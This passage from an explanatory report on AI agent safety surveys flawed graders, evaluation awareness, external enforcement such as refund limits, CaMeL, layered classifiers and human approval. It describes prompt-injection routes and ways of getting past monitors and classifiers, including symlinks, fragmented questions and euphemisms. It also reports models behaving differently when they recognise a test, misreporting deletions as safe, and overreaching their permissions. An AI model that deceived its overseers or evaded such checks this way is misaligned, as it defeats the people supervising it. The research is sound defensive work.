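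The models' own reports wouldn't have reliably shown whether the protected folder had been deleted. Two other models read the replies from trials in which the agent had deleted a folder containing the protected one. In 62% of these trials, the reply reported a deletion but also stated or implied that the protected folder was safe.

### Judges that misread the reply

Automatic graders also make mistakes. In another experiment, Leong asked models to check whether a notice was forged before acting on it, and software searched the replies for ten phrases such as "fabricated". The software marked all 150 of GPT-4.1-mini's replies as detecting the forgery. Two judge models that read the full replies did not agree on a single detection. In nearly every reply, the search had matched a denial, such as "there is no indication that this is a fabricated authority claim".

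Judge models can fail in a similar way. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models (1 to 8 billion weights) on five harmless datasets, then asked them 1,840 harmful questions from four benchmarks. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, judged the replies.

One of the datasets, ARC, contains multiple-choice school science questions. After training on it, a version of Qwen 4B answered many of the harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard classified many of these replies as unsafe, even though a reply of "C" can't help anyone commit a crime. For the ARC-trained version with the best exam accuracy, 48.7% of replies were judged harmful, compared with 27.0% for the original model. At least part of that increase probably occurred because the model had lost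 the ability to answer in sentences.

The benchmark also affected the conclusion. Llama 8B, fine-tuned on school mathematics, produced fewer harmful replies than the original model on one benchmark and more on another. A second judge checked whether replies complied with the request instead of whether they were harmful. It generally gave higher rates, because a model can answer a dangerous question safely without refusing. For the smallest Llama model, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training.

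These findings weaken some of the earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning damages safety, especially evidence from small models trained on narrow material and graded by how often they refuse. One example is the drop in strong refusals that Choudhari and Singh measured after training on a booking service's messages. A model that answers a harmful request with a line about check-in times counts as not refusing, even though its answer is harmless. Seth and colleagues also counted refusals, and they trained their models for only one pass through the data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally got worse in the first two passes and then recovered, so Seth and colleagues may have tested their models when safety was near its lowest.

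The best-known results are more reliable. Qi and colleagues used datasets of ordinary written answers, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues consider incoherent replies unlikely after training on one of those datasets, Alpaca. A judge's errors could not easily explain the rise in compliance that Guo and colleagues measured after training on Alpaca examples, from 0% to at least 59.6%. Fine-tuning can clearly weaken refusals, but the size of the effect in a particular small model, and sometimes its direction, is much less certain.

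Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity alongside safety scores. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to another language model, and a very high value can mean that the replies are gibberish.

Even a good judge makes errors, which limit how small a failure rate a test can measure. The judge in AuthorizationBench disagreed with a human checker on 3 of 100 verdicts. That matters little when the measured rate is 19.2%, but if the true rate were one in 1,000, errors at that level would far outnumber the real failures.

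### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test because it has picked up signs that it is being tested. The ability to recognize tests is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

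Models mention being tested far less often when nobody asks. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open-weight models questions from an honesty test and collected 3,000 replies from each. Depending on the model, between 0.17% and 6.1% of the replies contained any sign that the model took the question for a test, and most of those signs were weak or ambiguous. Yet the researchers could use each model's internal activity to distinguish test questions from ordinary ones better than chance. A tester who searches the replies for remarks about testing will therefore miss many cases in which a model recognizes a test.

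Statements about being tested appear more often in the output of some commercial models. According to Forkast, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found statements recognising an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would because it expects a grade, or worse because it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real. Its behavior can also depend on what it thinks the test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of its ability than when it treated them as a test of its limits.

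OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, however, Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol. In its reasoning during these exercises, Astra usually noted that the tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it expected no consequences. The two tests also differ in their tasks and scoring, which could be enough to explain the opposite results.

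Trials that a model recognises as tests do little to support the 3/n bound if the model behaves differently in them. If a model passes 300 trials but recognises half of them as tests, only the other 150 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the bound rises from 1% to 2%. The tester usually can't tell which trials the model recognised.

It is not yet clear how much test awareness matters in practice. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 5's outputs mention being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. But Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its outputs mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

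Testers can reduce the problem by testing models on real work. OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from its staff, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A clinic could do something similar with old requests and a copy of its database.

### What a tester can claim

Suppose the clinic runs 3,000 different requests from its own logs and finds no failures. It could then report the following:

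- **Rate:** no failures in 3,000 trials, so the true rate is probably below 0.1% under these conditions.
- **Setting:** past requests from this clinic, with the current system prompt and tools, on a copy of the database.
- **Attacker:** none.
- **Scoring rule:** any command that would have removed or overwritten a patient's record, checked against the database afterwards.
- **Model version:** the exact version that ran, with the date.

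The result would no longer apply as it stands if the clinic changed the system prompt or let the assistant read email from strangers. Identifying the model version takes care because a product's name isn't always enough. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Leong used commercial models through an intermediary service and could not confirm which version had answered.

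To support a claim of one failure in 100,000, the clinic would need about 300,000 different requests. At 20 a day, collecting them would take 41 years.

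## Which controls can be enforced outside the model, and what do they guarantee?

Software outside a model can guarantee that certain actions never take effect, whatever the model outputs. It can cap the size of a refund, for example, or keep an agent out of files it doesn't need. But it guarantees only what its rules specify, and it can apply those rules only to information it has. A cap on refunds doesn't ensure that the money goes to the right customer.

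### Enforcement after the output

Prompts and training can't bring the probability of a forbidden tool call to zero, so if a property must hold for every possible output, something that acts after the model has to enforce it. Suppose a gateway receives each tool call y and applies a rule:

action taken = y, if the rule allows y

action taken = none, otherwise

If every call passes through the gateway and the gateway applies the rule correctly, every action taken satisfies the rule. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, so it holds equally for a badly trained model and for one that an attacker has fooled.

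Computer security has used this design for half a century. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks a program's requested actions against a policy. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies his three requirements to agents. It must check every action, the program must not be able to alter the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough for people to verify. A second language model that approves or rejects tool calls isn't a reference monitor, however well it performs, because nobody can verify its billions of weights one by one.

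In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles that serve the same purpose. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. Another is fail-safe defaults, which means refusing any action that no rule explicitly allows.

### One refund limit in three places

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that may refund at most $100. The agent issues a refund by making a tool call with an order number and an amount. The shop could write "never refund more than $100" in the system prompt, or fine-tune the model on conversations in which the agent declines larger refunds. It could also program its payment server to reject any refund call above $100.

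Now a customer writes that a manager has already approved $500. If the limit is only in the prompt, the outcome depends on whether the model follows the shop's rule over the customer's claim, which a good model usually will. Fine-tuning may make the right response more likely, but a claim unlike those in the training data could still succeed, and later training for another purpose could weaken the effect. If the limit is on the server, the model may accept the claim and make the call, but the server rejects the call and no money moves.

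The other two methods are still useful when the server enforces the limit. The sentence in the prompt helps the agent explain the limit correctly. Without it, the agent might promise $500, fail to pay it, and anger the customer.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used security guidance, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a security control and to leave decisions about permissions to deterministic software. OWASP also warns, as Narisetty and colleagues note, that attackers can inject instructions into a model that screens for injections.

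*Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that a regulator who judges safety by the wording of prompts risks certifying a developer's intentions instead of the system's performance. The sentence in the shop's prompt is evidence of what the shop wanted, but an auditor can test the server's rule by sending it a call for $101 and checking whether the server rejects it.

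### What a $100 check lets through

The server check only compares the refund amount with $100. It would allow forty refunds of $99, totaling $3,960, or a refund on someone else's order. Preventing each of these requires another rule.

| Rule on the payment server | What it stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 | A $500 refund | Forty $99 refunds to one customer |
| No more than $100 per customer per month | All but the first of those refunds | A $99 refund on another customer's order |
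| The order must belong to the logged-in customer, and the money goes back to the card that paid | A refund to the wrong customer | A $99 refund for a vase that arrived intact |

The monthly rule requires a record of earlier refunds. The server has to update the record and approve the payment in a single step, because otherwise two calls that arrive together could both pass before either is recorded. For the ownership rule, the server has to take the customer's identity from the login, not from the tool call, because the model fills in the tool call and might use a name someone had typed into the conversation. Rules about orders and amounts can't establish whether the vase was broken, so the shop needs evidence, such as a photograph, or a person's judgement.

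A check can also fail because it interprets a call differently from the system that carries it out. If the server ignores the currency, a refund of 100 Kuwaiti dinars, worth more than $300, passes the check. If the agent can also issue gift cards through another tool, money can leave the shop without going through the refund check, which breaks Anderson's first requirement.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured how much such details matter by writing 33 working attack variants and counting how many each of four monitors would allow. The attacks targeted an agent that could send email, edit files and change industrial settings, and used tricks such as hiding an extra recipient in a list or writing a number as text.

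| What the monitor checks | Comparable refund rule | Attack variants allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Which tool the agent calls | The agent may issue refunds | 27 of 33 |
| The inputs, simply | The amount field is at most 100 | 18 of 33 |
| The inputs, after converting them to a standard form | The amount in dollars is at most 100 | 6 of 33 |
| Whether the call fits the current task, and where confidential data goes | The order is the one this customer asked about | 1 of 33 |

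The same team produced both the attacks and the monitors, so the exact counts may not carry over to other systems. The team also ran the strictest monitor with two small open-weight models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of runs, respectively, but the monitor let it through in only 1.3% and 7.7%. For the larger model, a defence that marked untrusted text and added an attack detector stopped every attack, though the attackers didn't adapt to it.

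In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations, most of what got past the strictest monitor was misuse of actions the task required, such as writing a false report to the permitted file or putting a phishing link in a permitted email. More checks on the inputs would not have stopped this misuse, just as they wouldn't stop the refund for the intact vase.

### Credentials, sandboxes, limits, approval and backups

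Restricted credentials are another external control. The system that holds the data or money looks up what the agent's account may do and refuses everything else. The shop's agent needs to read orders and request refunds, but not to change prices, export the customer list or create accounts. The token that an agent used to delete PocketOS's database violated the principle of least privilege. A credential doesn't show why a request was made, so the server treats a justified refund and a fraudulent one alike.

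A sandbox is an isolated environment for running an agent's code, in which the operating system or a virtual machine controls access to files and the network. It suits agents that write and run programs, but it can't check the content that passes through a permitted connection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction can still cause the agent to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A sandbox would also do little for the refund agent, because its most harmful action takes place on a payment server outside the sandbox.

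Spending and rate limits restrict how much money an agent can spend, or how many actions it can take, in a given period. If a shop's payment server allows the agent at most $2,000 in refunds a day and staff review them every three days, the shop can lose at most $6,000 between reviews, even if the agent approves every request. But the limit applies to legitimate and fraudulent refunds alike, so once fraudulent refunds have used up the day's allowance, honest customers have to wait.

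With human approval, the software holds a proposed action until a person accepts it. The acceptance has to arrive through a channel the model can't write to, or the model could approve its own action. The approver can judge only what the screen shows. If the model writes the description, a person may approve "small refund for damaged goods" without seeing that the order belongs to someone else. It is safer to show the order, customer and amount from the shop's own records. People who receive many requests also start to approve them too readily.

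Backups and delays let people undo the action, but they don't prevent it. The shop could hold each refund for 24 hours, which would give staff time to cancel it. A backup is useful only if the agent's credentials don't give it access to the backup. Neither measure helps once the agent has told a stranger a customer's address.

### Testing whether the checks work

Leong tested checks of this kind with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a sandbox with a real directory tree. Before calling the model, the software could issue a digital token that allowed deletions in one folder only. It never showed the token to the model. When the model generated a deletion request, the software identified the file it would affect and checked whether that file was in the permitted folder.

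No file outside the permitted folder was lost in 1,350 trials, but 750 of those trials ended before any model ran, because the software correctly rejected instructions that were forged, altered, out of date, reused or unsigned. In the other 600, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the software blocked every attempt.

The most informative attempts were the 34 that used a symbolic link, an entry inside the permitted folder that points to a location outside it. An earlier version of the check would have allowed all 34 because it compared only the text of the file path, not the location the link pointed to. The refund check that ignores currency has a similar flaw.

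The checks gave no protection against unwanted deletions inside the folder. In 42 trials, a correctly signed message asked for such a deletion, and the model carried it out in 31. The software did what its policy specified, but the policy could not distinguish a deletion the owner wanted from one an attacker had prompted. The same software let through wanted deletions in 120 of 150 trials. Most of the shortfall came from an output length limit that cut off some of Claude's replies, and with a higher limit the figure rose to 144.

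Leong describes this as a test of whether the checks function, not of how well they resist an attacker who studies them and adapts. Deterministic checks should score zero on the cases they were written for. The trials didn't cover stolen tokens or simultaneous requests. Further testing found that the software accepted an instruction dated ten minutes in the future, because it calculated a negative age and treated the instruction as fresh.

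### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Most of the checks so far examine a requested action but not where its details came from. They treat an order number from a fraudster's email the same as one from the shop's database. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which tracks where such details came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL extends Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant into two models.

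Suppose a shop employee tells the agent to issue the refund requested in the latest email. CaMeL would handle this as follows:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the order number and amount, and issues the refund.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records that the text came from an untrusted source. The planning model never sees the email.
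3. A second model reads the email and returns the order number and amount. This model has no tools, so instructions hidden in the email can't make it take an action.
4. The interpreter stores the two values and marks them as untrusted too, because they came from the email.
5. Before the refund call runs, a policy checks the values and their origin. It might allow the refund only if the shop's records link the order to the sender. Otherwise the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee.

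If the email also says to refund a second order, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step. Hidden instructions could still make the second model return the wrong order number. Willison's original proposal didn't address this risk, but CaMeL's labels and policies do.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. That suits an employee handling strangers' emails. If customers instructed the agent directly, the planning model would read instructions from the people the shop needs to guard against. Narisetty and colleagues point out that even an honest user can paste in text from an untrusted source. The shop would still need the limits on its payment server.

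### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks, such as handling email and making payments, and 629 attack cases. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary of the results, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks using OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for an agent without CaMeL, and used nearly three times as many tokens. None of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded.

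Later studies found larger drops in performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One of CaMeL's original authors worked on the study, so hostility to the design is unlikely to explain the result. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, which makes it hard to adjust to unexpected results. For the same reason, the researchers had to add the format of every tool's output to the tool descriptions.

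The figure from Peters-Gill and colleagues doesn't include the effect of security policies. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), CaMeL with its policies on completed only 18 of 48 runs of AgentDojo's banking tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. Some of the tasks require the agent to act on untrusted information, which the policies forbid. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which covers the whole benchmark, CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 tasks when no attack was present, while two other external systems, SecureClaw and Progent, each completed 59. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks, while four got past SecureClaw and 24 got past Progent. Both papers present rival systems and report tests of CaMeL in their own set-ups, so CaMeL's developers might have got better results.

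Policies may add less protection than the effort they require would suggest. Garby and colleagues classified 144 pairs, each combining a banking task with an attack. In 97, the attack needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, so keeping the email away from the planning model was generally enough to stop it. The policies mattered mainly for the other 47.

A strong model may also resist the attacks in a benchmark without external controls. In prompt-injection tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, even without CaMeL. They warn that this does not show general immunity, because the attacks were fixed in advance.

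### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the program. The text can still influence which of the planned steps run, a problem that *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls branch steering. If the employee asks the agent to refund damaged goods and reject other claims, the program contains both outcomes, and a false description in the email can trigger the refund.

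The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent retrieved the data, and the second summarized it in a request to the third. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The team then sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which stopped every attack in their tests but lowered task success on the maintenance benchmark by about three further points.

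CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that this makes some rules hard to express, such as a requirement to resolve or escalate every incident before the agent finishes. Their extension checks the whole program before it runs and rejects it if any possible path breaks such a rule. It simplifies loops to make this check feasible, so it sometimes rejects safe programs.

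The interpreter itself can have gaps. Garby and colleagues describe a leak through CaMeL's retry mechanism. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and because the program can try again, an attacker may be able to extract the whole secret one bit at a time. They built an alternative whose core security properties are proved by computer, which comes close to Anderson's demand for a monitor that people can verify. Attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both times, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. The proofs don't cover a false bill that the user has asked the agent to trust.

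All these systems are easier to apply when the agent makes structured tool calls. Coding agents often write free-form shell commands instead, and software has much more trouble working out what a shell command will do than reading an amount from a refund call. For such commands, *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent, which limits each tool call to what the task needs, and a simplified version of CaMeL. The CaMeL-style check made little difference to attacks. The Progent adaptation raised the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%, and it cut one measure of useful work by 64–75% on three of four models. The study limits these findings to its own adaptations, but they show that an external check doesn't always help.

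Researchers have also done little testing against attackers who know the defence. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent this way on a small open-weight model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote to bypass it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they used only one attack template and say a stronger, automatically optimised attack remains untested.

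### When the model changes

Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, sorts controls by whether they survive a change to the model's weights.

| Where the control operates | Example for the refund agent | After someone retrains the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | A trained habit of declining large refunds | Retraining can remove it |
| In the software that runs the agent | A check on each tool call | It survives unless the same person controls that software |
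| At the provider or in the infrastructure | The payment server's limit, or suspension of the account | It survives unless the same person controls the platform |

In practice, a system prompt belongs with trained habits in this scheme. Its text stays the same when the model is retrained, but its effect depends on the weights.

The table also shows who can defeat an external control. Ansari rates 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms and finds none adequate against a state-level organisation that hosts the model itself, because such an organisation can leave them out. Similarly, anyone with access to the shop's administrator account can change its $100 limit.

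The model behind a commercial service can also change without anyone attacking it. In one of Leong's experiments, GPT-4.1 made a forbidden delete call in 16 of 74 trials with one back-end version and in 1 of 126 with another, although the prompts and the model's name were the same. A company that relied on the model's behaviour would have had quite different protection depending on which version it reached. A payment server with a $100 limit would reject a $500 refund from either version.

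## How much do several layers add, and what do they cost?

Several layers can stop far more attacks than any one of them if different attacks defeat different layers. Three layers that miss 5%, 10% and 2% of attacks let through one in 10,000 if they fail independently (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.0001). If a shared weakness lets 1% of attacks past all three, about 100 times as many get through. Each layer also costs money and blocks some legitimate work.

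### When layers fail together

Testing the layers one at a time wouldn't reveal a shared weakness, because each layer can have the same miss rate in all of these cases:

| How the failures relate | Attacks that get through all three layers |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% of attacks defeat all three | about 1 in 100 |
| Every attack that defeats the best layer also defeats the others | 1 in 50 |

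In the last case, the two weaker layers add nothing. To find out which case applies, a tester has to run the same attacks against every layer and record which ones miss each attack. For two layers with miss rates a and b, the share of attacks that both miss is

ab + ρ × √( a(1 − a) × b(1 − b) )

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With miss rates of 5% and 10%, the share is 0.5% if ρ is zero and about 2.5% if ρ is 0.3.

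Layers can fail together for several reasons. A checker built from the same underlying model as the assistant may miss the same disguised requests. Two checkers trained on the same collection of jailbreaks may both miss a kind of jailbreak that isn't in it. If the assistant and its checker both read a stranger's email, the same text can mislead both. A database permission doesn't depend on the wording of the email, so it fails for different reasons.

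### Classifiers around the model

An input classifier is a model that screens what the user sends, and an output classifier screens the reply. Both are external controls, because separate software blocks the text when a classifier flags it. But the flag is a trained model's prediction, so unlike a limit on a payment server, a classifier catches a given attack only with some probability.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team started with a list of rules in ordinary language, which they also called a constitution, though it is separate from the one that describes Claude's character. The rules allow explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal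 training wrote questions and answers for each category, and the team varied them through translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. They then fine-tuned Claude models on this data to make the classifiers. The output classifier updates its score with every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

In an automated test on chemical weapons, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its ordinary safety training, and less than 5% succeeded with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

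The paper's best-known result comes from an earlier prototype. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most forbidden questions in a field. No tester reported one that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. These testers did not target the later, cheaper version.

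A sample of the testers' prompts gives a rare measurement of what each layer contributed:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training probably looks weaker here than it is, because the testers had often reworded their questions to seem harmless. This also explains why even a model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the questions.

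### One better-informed classifier

Attackers later found ways around the input and output classifiers, because each checked only half of the conversation. They could scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, so the input classifier received only fragments. They could also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings", so the output classifier received text resembling a recipe.

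*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the request. It did better than the two separate classifiers but took 50% more compute to run. The improvement suggests that the text each layer reads may matter more than the number of layers.

To reduce computation, the final version first checks every conversation with a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the main model's internal activity as it writes. The main model has already done most of the computation, so the probe adds almost none. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the software then combines the two scores.

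| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system's saving is 40 times compared with the exchange classifier, which is the paper's headline figure, and about 29 times compared with the older pair. At the final system's refusal rate, a service with 200,000 requests a day would refuse about 100.

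The savings are better established than the gain in security. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the older pair's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They found no universal jailbreaks for the final system and four for the older pair. Experts outside the bounty programme found some universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

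The probe also provides direct evidence on shared failures. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the scores of two separate classifiers agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with those of a separate classifier. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. All three had learned from the same kind of data, so the probe probably helped more because it used a different signal, the main model's internal activity. But fine-tuning the main model changes this activity, so it might damage the probe and the model's refusals together. The paper didn't test this.

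The effect of adding layers also depends on how they are connected. If any layer can block a request by itself, an attack has to get past all of them, but their false alarms add up. Three layers that each independently block 1% of legitimate requests will together block almost 3%. Using a cheap check to decide which requests an expensive one examines saves money and reduces false alarms, but an attack then gets through if it fools either check.

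### Classifiers in released models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for hacking and biology, alongside safety training, access controls and later analysis of how people used the model. The company set the hacking classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Blocked requests go to a less capable Claude model.

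Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite these safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

The safeguards disrupted biology work the most, blocking almost all biology queries when Fable 5 launched. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. An August update reduced such switches by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), but the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic reports that its successor, Fable 5.1, raises fewer false alarms on hacking-related requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but still blocks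 more than Opus 5 does.

### A flag that stops nothing

A layer can detect an attack and still fail to stop it. In tests of Anthropic's early prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged a reply. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026) examines a similar problem in agents that review their own plans before acting.

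Suppose the review catches a malicious step with probability d, and the software then stops the run with probability e. A single review stops a fraction d × e of attacks. If e is zero, improving the review makes no difference.

Wang inserted a malicious step into agents' plans and put it back whenever an agent revised its plan. The attack succeeded in 48.3% of runs when the software only recorded the review's warnings, and in 10.8% when any warning ended the run.

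Enforcing the warnings evidently helped, but these two figures are shaky. They come from about 200 runs per condition on a mix of commercial and open-weight models, but another part of the paper gives 723 runs for the same 48.3%. Neither figure fits Wang's theory, which predicts a success rate near 100% without enforcement and at least 29% with it. A larger experiment is more convincing. In 11,414 runs on five commercial models, the success rate fell from 58.0% to 5.3%.

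Both experiments assumed an attacker who could rewrite the agent's plan, which few attackers can do. When the malicious instruction arrived in a tool's output, the usual route for prompt injection, the attack succeeded in two of 110 runs without enforcement and one of 111 with enforcement. Wang also concludes that five common agent frameworks ignore such warnings by default, but tested two of them, AutoGen and LangChain, only in simulations based on their code.

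Even with enforcement on, attacks on Grok 4.3 succeeded 31.7% of the time in the larger experiment, mostly because the software couldn't find a clear verdict in the review and let the run continue. It could have stopped runs with unclear verdicts instead, but that would have caused more false alarms. As tested, enforcement wrongly stopped four of 250 harmless runs.

Wang also tried using another company's model as the reviewer, since it might share fewer failures with the model that wrote the plan. Attacks succeeded more often than when a model reviewed its own plan (10.3% against 4.5%). Wang blames blind spots that the companies' models share, but a model shares all its blind spots with itself, so this can't explain why the outside reviewer did worse. All of the successes came from plans written by GPT-5.5, and a likelier cause is that the model reviewing those plans was weak at it.

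The best result, 1.1%, came from adding a check that compared the agent's plan with a clean version and stopped the run if they differed too much. But when an attacker could try eight versions of the malicious step, more than half of the attacks got past this check.

### People as a layer

Many systems ask a person to approve an agent's proposed actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance or reading unrelated private messages.

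One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the person was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
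| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The group that wrote its own rules blocked the least overreach, though the difference from the model-screened group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple tests. Its participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked. All three groups said they felt well in control.

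Mistakes in one layer can cancel correct detections by another, as happened in the model-screened group. The model referred all seven overreach actions to every participant, but the participants approved almost half of them.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and users are entitled to accept help they didn't ask for. People may also have been more relaxed than they would be with their own money and messages, because nothing real was at stake. But up to 48% of those asked approved a public post announcing that they were travelling.

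Approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests with less thought as they pile up, could make people a weaker layer over time. Yan cites earlier work suggesting that repeated prompts become less effective, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it. The group with the most prompts approved the smallest share of overreach, though a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show what happens after months of daily requests.

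In the experiment, people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that pace, approving 200,000 actions a day would take about 440 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 55 people.

### What outside layers leave uncovered

Checks on actions do little to prevent bad advice. If the clinic's assistant recommends ten times the right dose, it hasn't exceeded any permission. Ordinary software could compare the dose with a reference table if the assistant states the drug, the dose and the patient's weight in fixed fields. But a table can't show whether a patient with a particular pain should wait a week to see a doctor, so a clinician still has to read such advice critically.

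Outside checks also struggle to judge intent when the action is permitted. Anthropic points out that a legitimate security test can involve the same steps as a break-in, and that the difference is who does it and with what authorisation. Biology has the same problem, since making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. A provider can check the person as well as the request. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for instance, gives approved professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards. This helps honest researchers, but it wouldn't stop an approved user who turned malicious or someone who stole that user's account.

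Strict limits can make a model much less useful. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% in testing affected by its safeguards. The loss depends on how well a limit separates harmful work from useful work, and some limits block almost no useful work. In Yan's experiment, a "never" rule for private data would have blocked every overreach action in that category and no necessary ones, though most participants chose "ask" instead.

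Finally, Ansari's comparison showed that an outside control is secure only while somebody else operates it. A bank's payment limits meet that condition, but they protect only the bank's own systems and can't stop an open-weight model from explaining how to make a weapon.

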